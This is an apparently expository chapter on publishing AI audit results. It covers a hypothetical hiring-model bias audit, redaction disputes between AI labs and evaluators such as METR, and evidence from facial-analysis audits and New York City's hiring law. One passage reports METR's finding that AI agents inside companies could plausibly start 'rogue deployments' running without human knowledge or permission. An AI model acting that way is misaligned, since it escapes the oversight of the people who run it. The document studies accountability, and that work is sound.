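If the provider still refuses, the opinion should depend on what is missing. Without the training records, the auditor of the screening model could still report the selection rates, with a reservation about their cause. If the provider refused to reveal which version the hotel chain used, the auditor would have to withhold an opinion on the chain's system. If the tests have already shown that the model breaks the four-fifths rule, the auditor should report that failure whatever the provider refuses to show.

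If a provider refuses access to some material, the auditor should not agree to redraw the scope to exclude it, because the report could then carry a favourable opinion with no sign of the refusal. Regulators and customers also have to treat a withheld opinion as a failure to obtain a favourable one. Otherwise, a provider that expects an unfavourable opinion would do better to refuse access.

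## Who is told what

An auditor's opinion on the screening model helps the hotel chain and its applicants only if they hear it. But the full report may quote applicants' CVs and explain how the provider trains its models and how to get past its filters. The auditor therefore has to prepare several versions, and the provider usually wants a say in what they include.

### Seven audiences

| Audience | What it needs | What could harm others if it got out | Usual form |
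|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | The inputs, code and settings that reproduce each fault | Applicants' personal data, the auditor's private tests | Remediation list |
| Executives | How serious each fault is and what to fix first | Names of staff who spoke frankly | Full report without those names |
| Board | Whether the executives knew of the faults and dealt with them | The same names, and trade secrets | Full report, presented by the auditor |
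| Regulators | The opinion, the evidence and the provider's objections | Trade secrets, unrepaired security flaws | Confidential filing |
| Business customers and insurers | The versions, uses and dates covered, and any fault that could cost them money | Instructions for attacks, other clients' data | Summary with attestation |
| Outside researchers | Enough method and data to check the conclusion | Private tests, dangerous prompts, personal data | Technical appendix or supervised access |
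| The public | What the auditor examined and concluded, who paid, and what was missing | Any of the details above | Public report |

Engineers need the most detail about each fault. To repair the surname check, they need the lines of code, the client's settings and a few applications that the check wrongly dropped. The auditor keeps the other test applications private for a retest.

Executives decide what to repair and whether to delay the next release, and the board judges the executives. If an executive saw a bad test result and released the model anyway, directors who hear about the audit only from that executive may never learn of it. In American listed companies, the financial auditor reports to a committee of independent directors for much the same reason. An AI auditor could present the full report to the board and ask the executives to leave for part of the meeting.

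Regulators may have to order a repair or defend a fine in court, so they need the evidence as well as the opinion. The hotel chain needs only to know which version the auditor tested, for which jobs, and whether the test included the chain's own instructions. Cloud-computing companies already answer similar questions with a SOC 2 report, an accountant's examination of their controls in areas such as security. They show it to customers under a confidentiality agreement, and can give a shorter version, SOC 3, to anyone. An AI auditor could likewise attest that a summary agrees with the full report. An insurer would also ask how many applicants the fault affected, since that affects the size of a claim.

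Outside researchers want to check the auditor's reasoning. Cotra argues that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists don't have to trust their judgement on hard questions. AI companies could then learn about each other's safety methods, which they find legally and socially difficult to share in private. Scientists with less to gain from rapid progress than AI companies' employees could help set standards. Outsiders could also tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. Cotra accepts that there are limits. In the Hugging Face case, METR's investigators described their methods but did not publish their prompts or code.

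A woman the model rejected needs to know whether the audit covered the version that scored her, what the auditor concluded, and how to complain, but she doesn't need the source code. She also needs to know the auditor's reservations, which are easy to lose when somebody shortens a report. If the opinion is favourable except for kitchen work, every version of the report should include that exception, and the auditor should write or at least sign each one.

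### Correcting an error or changing a conclusion

Before release, the provider normally gets a draft and a short time to point out mistakes. Suppose the audit applies the four-fifths rule to the observed ratio of selection rates, and the draft reports that the model selected 300 of 1,000 men and 234 of 1,000 women. The ratio is 0.78, so the model fails. The provider then uses server logs to show that 30 of the women's applications never reached the model because the auditor's upload failed. The auditor had counted them as rejections. Without them, the women's rate is 234 out of 970, the ratio is 0.804 and the model passes.

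The provider wants a better result, but it is right about the 30 applications, so the auditor must correct the figure even though this reverses the conclusion. The auditor should also check whether the same failure affected the men. If the failure lost 25 of the men's applications, their rate is 300 out of 975, the ratio is 0.784 and the model fails. Providers have little reason to look for mistakes in their favour, so the auditor must apply every correction to all of the data.

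Suppose the provider accepts 0.784 but asks the auditor to leave out the kitchen jobs, because the hotel chain's recruiters read all of those applications anyway. The chain's records may settle the factual question of whether the recruiters do this, but whether the criterion should exclude kitchen jobs is a matter of judgement, which the auditor should have settled before the first run. The auditor can mention the recruiters' practice and even give a second ratio without those jobs, but should base the conclusion on the original criterion. If the provider asks the auditor to replace "fails" with "is broadly in line with", it is not correcting an error.

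It helps if the provider makes its objections in writing, with evidence, and the auditor records what changed. METR (2026) published the original and updated versions of its May review of Anthropic side by side, with an appendix on the differences. For the October review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company's feedback led to minor changes in wording and some improvements in method, but changed no conclusions. Statements like this are useful, but readers can check them only if they can see the earlier draft. If the two sides still disagree, the auditor can publish the provider's reply alongside the report.

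### Time to fix dangerous faults

Some faults are dangerous to publish before the provider has repaired them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. An auditor who finds a way to extract applicants' addresses from the screening model could follow the same rule. The deadline has to be set in advance, or the provider can postpone publication by never finishing the repair.

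An auditor who finds bias in a model should make sure that affected clients hear about it at once, even if the public report comes later. Suppose a hotel chain uses a model whose surname check drops married women's applications. If the auditor waits 90 days to report this, the chain will go on losing those applications for another 90 days, when it could have switched the check off in an afternoon. Waiting has little benefit, because strangers can't do much harm with the information.

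Confidentiality can also be a reward for fixing problems. When the PCAOB, which oversees American financial auditors, criticises an audit firm's quality controls, it keeps the criticism confidential for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm hasn't dealt with the problem by then. The same rule would suit sloppy record-keeping at an AI provider, but not a fault that has already harmed people, because if the provider fixed the surname check within the year, the women it had excluded would never find out.

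### The dispute over publication rights

After corrections and repairs, the provider asks for redactions, which remove information before the report goes to a wider audience. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

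The same sources said both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and one source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

The companies' main worry was that evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to competitors. Anthropic's general reasons for not publishing everything are that some safety information would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. These are reasonable grounds for letting companies remove particular facts, but not for letting them approve an evaluator's conclusions.

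The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk, which makes the evaluators' work difficult. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, a company's computing budget might help a competitor plan, but it might also show how fast the company could build a more dangerous model. The companies already choose their evaluators, and some experts feared that, without agreed standards or laws, the companies could also dictate how outsiders examine them.

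Two of the safeguards under discussion would have drawbacks. Having the company's employees watch the evaluators at work would show the employees what the evaluators were looking for. Barring evaluators placed inside one company from working at another at the same time would make leaks less likely, but few people have the necessary skills, and those who have seen only one company can't easily tell whether its practices are unusually poor.

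Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, drew their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. Anthropic therefore has the most control over new firms, which are the least able to resist it.

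Anthropic's account of its established evaluators is hard to reconcile with a review that METR published a week later. Jurkovic and colleagues write that Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, so it may have been describing its usual behaviour rather than its contractual rights. But an evaluator who knows that the company can block a report has a reason to soften it before the company asks. The team was engaged before Anthropic announced new arrangements on 15 October, and it expected different terms in future. For METR's November assessment, the company's stated right was to redact non-public information.

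### METR's redaction statements

METR now states at the top of such reports whether the company redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Suppose an audit report on the screening model omits the provider's training method. If the auditor states that nothing important to the conclusion is missing, the hotel chain has less reason to suspect that the omitted details would reveal a worse selection rate.

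METR's *Frontier Risk Report* came from a pilot with four AI companies in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what non-public information to disclose, and then wrote the public report. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop.

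The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies did not redact anything important to its conclusions.

This statement is valuable, but it does not cover every redaction. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. The companies also removed some interesting supporting details that METR did not flag. Even if those details were unimportant to METR's conclusions, they may have mattered to somebody else, such as a bank choosing between two providers. The bank would have learned little from the report anyway, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

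The pilot also let any company withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers can't learn from a redaction statement that a company withdrew before publication. Nothing suggests that a fifth company did so, but readers have no way to rule it out. If the company with the weakest safeguards withdraws, the report makes the industry look safer than it is.

As in the Hugging Face investigation, METR's wish to stay on good terms with AI companies affected some of its decisions. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but wanting to stay on good terms with the companies may make more claims seem weak. METR calls for clearer disclosure standards.

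A company can also keep evidence out of its report entirely, leaving nothing to redact. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in that report. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see, and METR did not assess whether it was appropriate to leave this material out. A reader who saw only that there were no redactions to discuss could easily think the report was complete.

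### The assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR had to publish a much less reassuring redaction statement with its assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but not the majority of its most informative evidence. In the statement, METR lists important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and says that it describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information.

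Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The published part of this evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores on this index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The published figures therefore suggest some acceleration, but it could be very small.

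Readers can check even less about what caused the increase. METR estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of it by October 2026, but the estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building better AI.) Without that analysis, outsiders can't properly judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

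METR's conclusion has some indirect support. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and people who change their minds after seeing secret evidence are more convincing than people who find what they expected. Anthropic says it broadly agrees with the findings, but this is weaker support, because a company hoping to sell shares at a very high valuation may not mind a report that its research has doubled in speed, even if the report also invites regulation.

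A trustworthy summary is almost as good as the evidence only when the evidence is clear. METR writes that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so another competent team might have read it differently. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes it.

A reader can still be fairly confident that Anthropic's progress has sped up. The factor of two is best treated as the judgement of well-informed experts, and the 80 per cent as their rough guess. Anyone deciding whether to slow AI research by law would need to see more evidence.

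### Showing an official body the full text

One remedy is to let an official body read what the public can't. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report on 27 November. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that the withheld information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

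Byrne (2026), replying the same day, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne rightly argues that a reason to keep information from competitors is not, by itself, a reason to keep it from a committee that promises not to publish it. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena the report.

Legislators may leak a document, though, and few of them could tell whether an ambiguous training measurement supports METR's conclusion. A public body with technical staff, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, would be better placed to read the full text and tell the committee whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Of the remedies considered here, this would have done the most to make METR's assessment verifiable without helping competitors.

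### An arbiter, standard terms and public registers

An arbiter for redactions would see each proposed cut and the company's reason for it, then decide whether the need for secrecy outweighs the reader's interest in the information. The arbiter could also order a compromise, such as publishing a range instead of an exact figure, or releasing the figure six months later. Brundage and colleagues want an independent body to handle disputes about access, and that body could handle disputes about redactions too.

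In the November case, an arbiter might well have sided with Anthropic, because publishing the details of how a company speeds up its AI research could help others do the same. That would worry anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast. Readers would have seen no more of the evidence, but they would have known that someone other than Anthropic had approved the cuts.

Standard contract terms would settle many of these disputes before anyone knew the results. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. For publication, an audit contract should at least state that:

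- the provider may correct facts but has no right to approve the conclusions
- it may redact only for listed reasons, such as personal data, security flaws and trade secrets
- it must send its objections by a fixed date, after which the auditor may publish
- the auditor may disclose that redactions exist, describe them in general terms and explain how they affect the conclusion
- the auditor may disclose that the provider ended the audit early.

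Some contracts may already go further. According to Stan, Reuters saw one stating that the AI companies using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the companies' consent. Standard terms would help new evaluators most, because they have little power to negotiate and could point to what others had signed. But a provider can still insist on changes, so customers should ask whether the auditor's terms were altered.

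A public register would list each audit when it began, naming the provider and auditor and giving the scope, criteria and planned report date. The auditor would later add its opinion or record that the audit had stopped. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for a similar reason: a drug company might otherwise publish only the trials that went well. California's new register lists auditors rather than audits, so it would not reveal that an audit had been abandoned.

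A register costs little and needn't reveal trade secrets. It would have prevented a silent exit from the pilot earlier in the year, though it would not have made METR's November evidence easier to check. Without that exit option, companies could have stayed away, since METR offered it to help maintain good relations with them. A voluntary register would therefore tend to miss the providers with the most to hide, unless a regulator or large customers insisted on an entry.

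## Whether publishing results changes what providers do

Arguments over redaction matter only if somebody acts on what an auditor publishes. If the auditor of the screening model publishes a finding that the model selects women at 0.7 times the rate of men, the provider might repair it for several reasons, and researchers would need different evidence for each.

- **Customers leave.** The hotel chain cancels its contract, and the provider fixes the model to keep its other clients. Researchers would need sales figures from before and after publication, and the same figures for similar products that had no bad report.
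- **Regulators act.** An authority reads the report and orders a repair. The evidence would be an order that cites the audit, followed by a change in the product.
- **Reputation suffers.** The provider worries about investors, recruits and journalists even if sales hold up. Ideally, researchers would send findings to many companies, publish a randomly chosen half, and compare the repairs.
- **Engineers learn of the fault.** They would have fixed it earlier if they had known. In that case the repair should follow a private report just as quickly, and publication adds nothing.

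The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence that audits can change behaviour, but the change didn't depend on publication, since the auditors reported only to the plants and the regulator. Evidence that AI audits change behaviour is thinner. Birhane and colleagues concluded that they seldom had effects such as recalls, redesigns and new company policies.

### The facial analysis audits

The best-known before-and-after comparison concerns software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. In May 2017 the Gender Shades study, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products from IBM and Microsoft, and Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii. It used photographs of members of parliament, balanced fairly evenly by sex and by lighter and darker skin. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the paper,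 which didn't name them, on 19 December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The "gap" in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error rates among the groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
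|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

The named companies' products improved a great deal, mostly for the people they had served worst. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, so the audit very probably had some influence.

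It is unclear how much the audit influenced the companies it named. Nobody tested the two unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse start. Image recognition was also improving generally during those 15 months. The audit also affected Kairos, which responded to it in public.

The timing also makes it hard to tell whether the companies acted because they had learned of a fault or because they expected publication to embarrass them. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the paper and only two weeks after the New York Times reported the results, so its engineers must have done most of the work before the public heard anything. Microsoft and Megvii took about six months.

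Some of the improvement may also be specific to the test. The companies did not have the photographs, but the paper contained enough detail for them to build a similar set. IBM did so and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, counting only answers to which its software gave a confidence score of at least 99 per cent. The researchers measured an error rate of 17 per cent.

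Later tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published in 2019, covered 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person. Many did much worse on Asian and African American faces. These results don't contradict the follow-up, which tested a different task, but they suggest that the industry had fixed what the audit measured and left similar faults elsewhere. In one attempt at repair, IBM assembled a more varied set of faces from photographs on the website Flickr, but the people in them had never agreed to this use.

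In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of the technology to the police. The audit had helped make facial recognition controversial, but the nationwide protests over racism and policing at the time were probably the more immediate cause of these decisions.

Buolamwini and Gebru named several competitors at once, so a company that did nothing risked looking worse than its rivals. METR avoided comparing the four AI companies in its pilot, so the pilot lacked this source of pressure.

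### New York City's hiring law

New York City's law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023. It requires a yearly audit for bias by sex and race. Employers must post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' selection or scoring rates. Its supporters expected applicants to avoid employers that used biased tools, and employers to look for fairer tools.

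The law puts these duties on employers because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. If our hotel chain recruits in New York, the chain, not the provider, has to publish an audit of the screening model. The law would affect the provider only if the chain complained or went to a competitor.

Few employers have published audits or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

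The other employers may not have broken the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. The hotel chain must therefore publish an audit if its recruiters treat the score as the main factor, but another chain using the same model would not have to if its recruiters gave the score the same weight as references.

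Each employer decides for itself whether New York City's law on AI in hiring applies to it, and outsiders can't check that decision. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An earlier draft of the rules would have covered most tools, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). Ben Fichter, whose firm audits hiring software, said many employers argue that their tool falls outside the law because it "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making". That argument is weak because the rules also cover tools that people rely on more than any other factor when making a decision.

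The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 ratios the researchers collected were below 0.8, the minimum under the four-fifths rule, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, break that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

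Employers have a financial reason to keep bad results private. The researchers put the maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.7 would help the plaintiffs.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a much longer search, which found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. The audits covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. Many of them lacked data on applicants' sex or race, which can hide a breach of the four-fifths rule. Suppose a report shows that a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. If another 20 women applied without stating their sex and the tool rejected them all, the women's true selection rate is 35 per cent and the ratio is 0.70.

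Some employers also posted each year's audit at the same web address, which erased the previous one. This makes it hard to tell whether a tool became fairer after publication.

### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law in the first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. They also found that 75 per cent of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

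Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department had depended mainly on complaints, although it could have looked for violations itself. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a way of finding offenders without them. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

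The department may have become more active since. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement. The law firm advises companies to list all their automated hiring tools now.

New York's experience is weak evidence of how providers respond to bad publicity, because there was so little publicity. It is much better evidence that a duty to publish fails when each company decides whether the duty applies and nobody checks. One employer did change its behaviour, by using automated tools only for jobs outside the city. It is unclear whether applicants gained from this, since no law requires employers to publish the selection rates of their human recruiters.

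### Responses to evaluations of frontier models

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, is the largest study of how AI companies respond to outsiders' findings. Stephen Casper, who also led the paper on the limits of black-box access, and three colleagues at the centre collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports dated from March 2023 to August 2026 and contained 1,120 findings.

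The researchers classed 211 of these findings as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. Of those, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and said that the finding prompted it.

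They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 per cent. They also checked whether governments had taken up the 211 adverse findings and found some sign of this for 40, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86 per cent of significant findings that have no documented response, because a company that repaired a fault quietly, or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator, is counted as not having responded. If companies had quietly fixed half of these 154 findings, they would have dealt with 57 per cent of all the significant findings. The figures can also overstate the evaluators' effect, because a company may credit an outsider for a safeguard it had already planned, and an announced safeguard may not work.

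The study gives stronger evidence about what the public can verify. Someone who reads about a dangerous fault in a frontier model usually can't find out whether the company has fixed it. Companies could easily change this by publishing a reply to each finding. The Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to do this for their auditors' recommendations. The researchers also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for responding to a finding, repairing the fault and checking the repair.

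### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Restaurant inspection results have been published for longer, and researchers have disagreed about the effects of that too. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their latest hygiene inspection grade in the window. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) compared the county with the rest of California and found that inspection scores rose, diners paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent. For years this was a leading example of how publication can protect people.

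Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis with more data, and the fall in illness no longer looked like an effect of the cards. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the cards appeared, so illness was likely to fall anyway. Nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same drop. The facial analysis follow-up had no such comparison, because it lacked earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos.

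Higher scores are also ambiguous, because they can come from cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Ho (2012) found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A. In New York City, a good score was a poor predictor of a restaurant's cleanliness at later inspections.

Even so, a restaurant grade posted in the window is far more useful to a diner than New York's bias audits are to a job applicant. The diner sees the grade when choosing where to eat and can go somewhere else. The students who looked for bias audits clicked through an average of 19 web pages per employer, often without finding an audit, and someone who needs a job may apply whatever ratio the audit reports.

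### Audits as advertising

A favourable audit can mislead people if a company uses it to answer criticism the auditor never examined. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to the police, advertised that its product was "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a method used by the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that the main objection to Clearview was how it had obtained its photographs of faces, which had led to legal action in several places. Perfect accuracy would not answer that objection, and might make the product more intrusive.

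HireVue, which sells hiring assessments, published the favourable conclusions of an audit it had commissioned from the consulting firm ORCAA. The audit covered only the use of HireVue's assessments for people early in their careers. Critics complained that HireVue presented the result as a broader endorsement, and that the focus on fairness between groups distracted from whether the assessments could identify good employees at all.

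The second complaint also applies to the New York audits. A program that picked applicants at random would select men and women at nearly the same rate, so it would easily satisfy the four-fifths rule. In NYU's *New York has new rules on AI hiring tools*, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich warns that weak audits could give a stamp of approval to "nonsensical" programs that are little better than chance.

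The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls this use of inadequate audits "audit-washing". It cites privacy settlements with the Federal Trade Commission, which often require companies to commission outside assessments of their privacy practices. One assessment suggested that Google had complied perfectly during a period when the company lost several court rulings over its services.

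An honest, critical audit can also have little effect. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned an audit of its record on civil rights. The 89-page final report, published in July 2020, described some of the company's decisions as serious setbacks. It made headlines, but nothing obliged Facebook to follow the recommendations. Its chief operating officer said that it would not make every change the auditors wanted, though the company did hire a senior official for civil rights. The German Marshall Fund concludes that damage to a company's reputation is not enough to force reform. That seems right for a company whose users have few alternatives, but a small provider with ten corporate clients has more to lose from a bad report.

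### When companies stop cooperating

Publication can also make the next audit harder. A provider harmed by an honest report may refuse access, choose a milder auditor or cut off researchers who study it uninvited. X changed its auditor after a critical report under the Digital Services Act, though the report may not have been the reason. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements on its platform. Facebook said their data collection method threatened users' privacy, while the researchers said Facebook was trying to silence them.

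An auditor could respond by publishing less, but then the provider controls what the public learns. It is better to make audits harder to refuse. A regulator can require them, and a large customer such as the hotel chain can require the provider by contract to publish the result and accept a repeat test.

### Standard formats and legal protection

Standard report formats would make it harder to use audits for advertising or concealment. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audit laws require accessible, standardised reports in a central repository, and that old reports stay available. A standard first page could state which product and uses the auditor tested, how many applicants had missing data, and which common complaints the audit did not address. Such a page would have immediately shown HireVue's customers how narrow its audit was. But a standard format can't ensure that the auditor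 asked the right question, and a repository doesn't help if most employers decide they don't need to use it.

Auditors who work without permission also need legal protection. To test an American product, they may have to break its terms of service, for example by sending CVs for made-up people. The company may then threaten to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. Raji and colleagues list legal immunity among the protections an audit system can give auditors. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and a search for bias may not count as security research.

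Shayne Longpre and co-authors (2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. This would help, but a company could withdraw its promise after an embarrassing report, so a law would be more reliable. To be protected, researchers should have to meet conditions such as collecting as little personal data as possible and warning the company before publishing a dangerous flaw. Protection shouldn't depend on whether the company accepts the findings.

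Companies that publish their own bad results may want protection too. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body has offered employers a safe harbour, a promise that an audit they publish under a local law won't expose them to liability. Full immunity would encourage honesty but take away the rejected applicants' best evidence. As a compromise, regulators could waive fines if the employer repairs the fault by a set date, while applicants keep their right to sue. Employers would still have a reason to hide bad results, so the penalty for not publishing would also have to rise.

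Whatever the law requires, the auditor can plan a second test from the start. For the screening model, the auditor would run a new sample of applications six months after the report and publish the new ratio beside the old one. Doing the same for several competing products, including some whose results were not yet public, would make it much clearer whether publication had caused any change.
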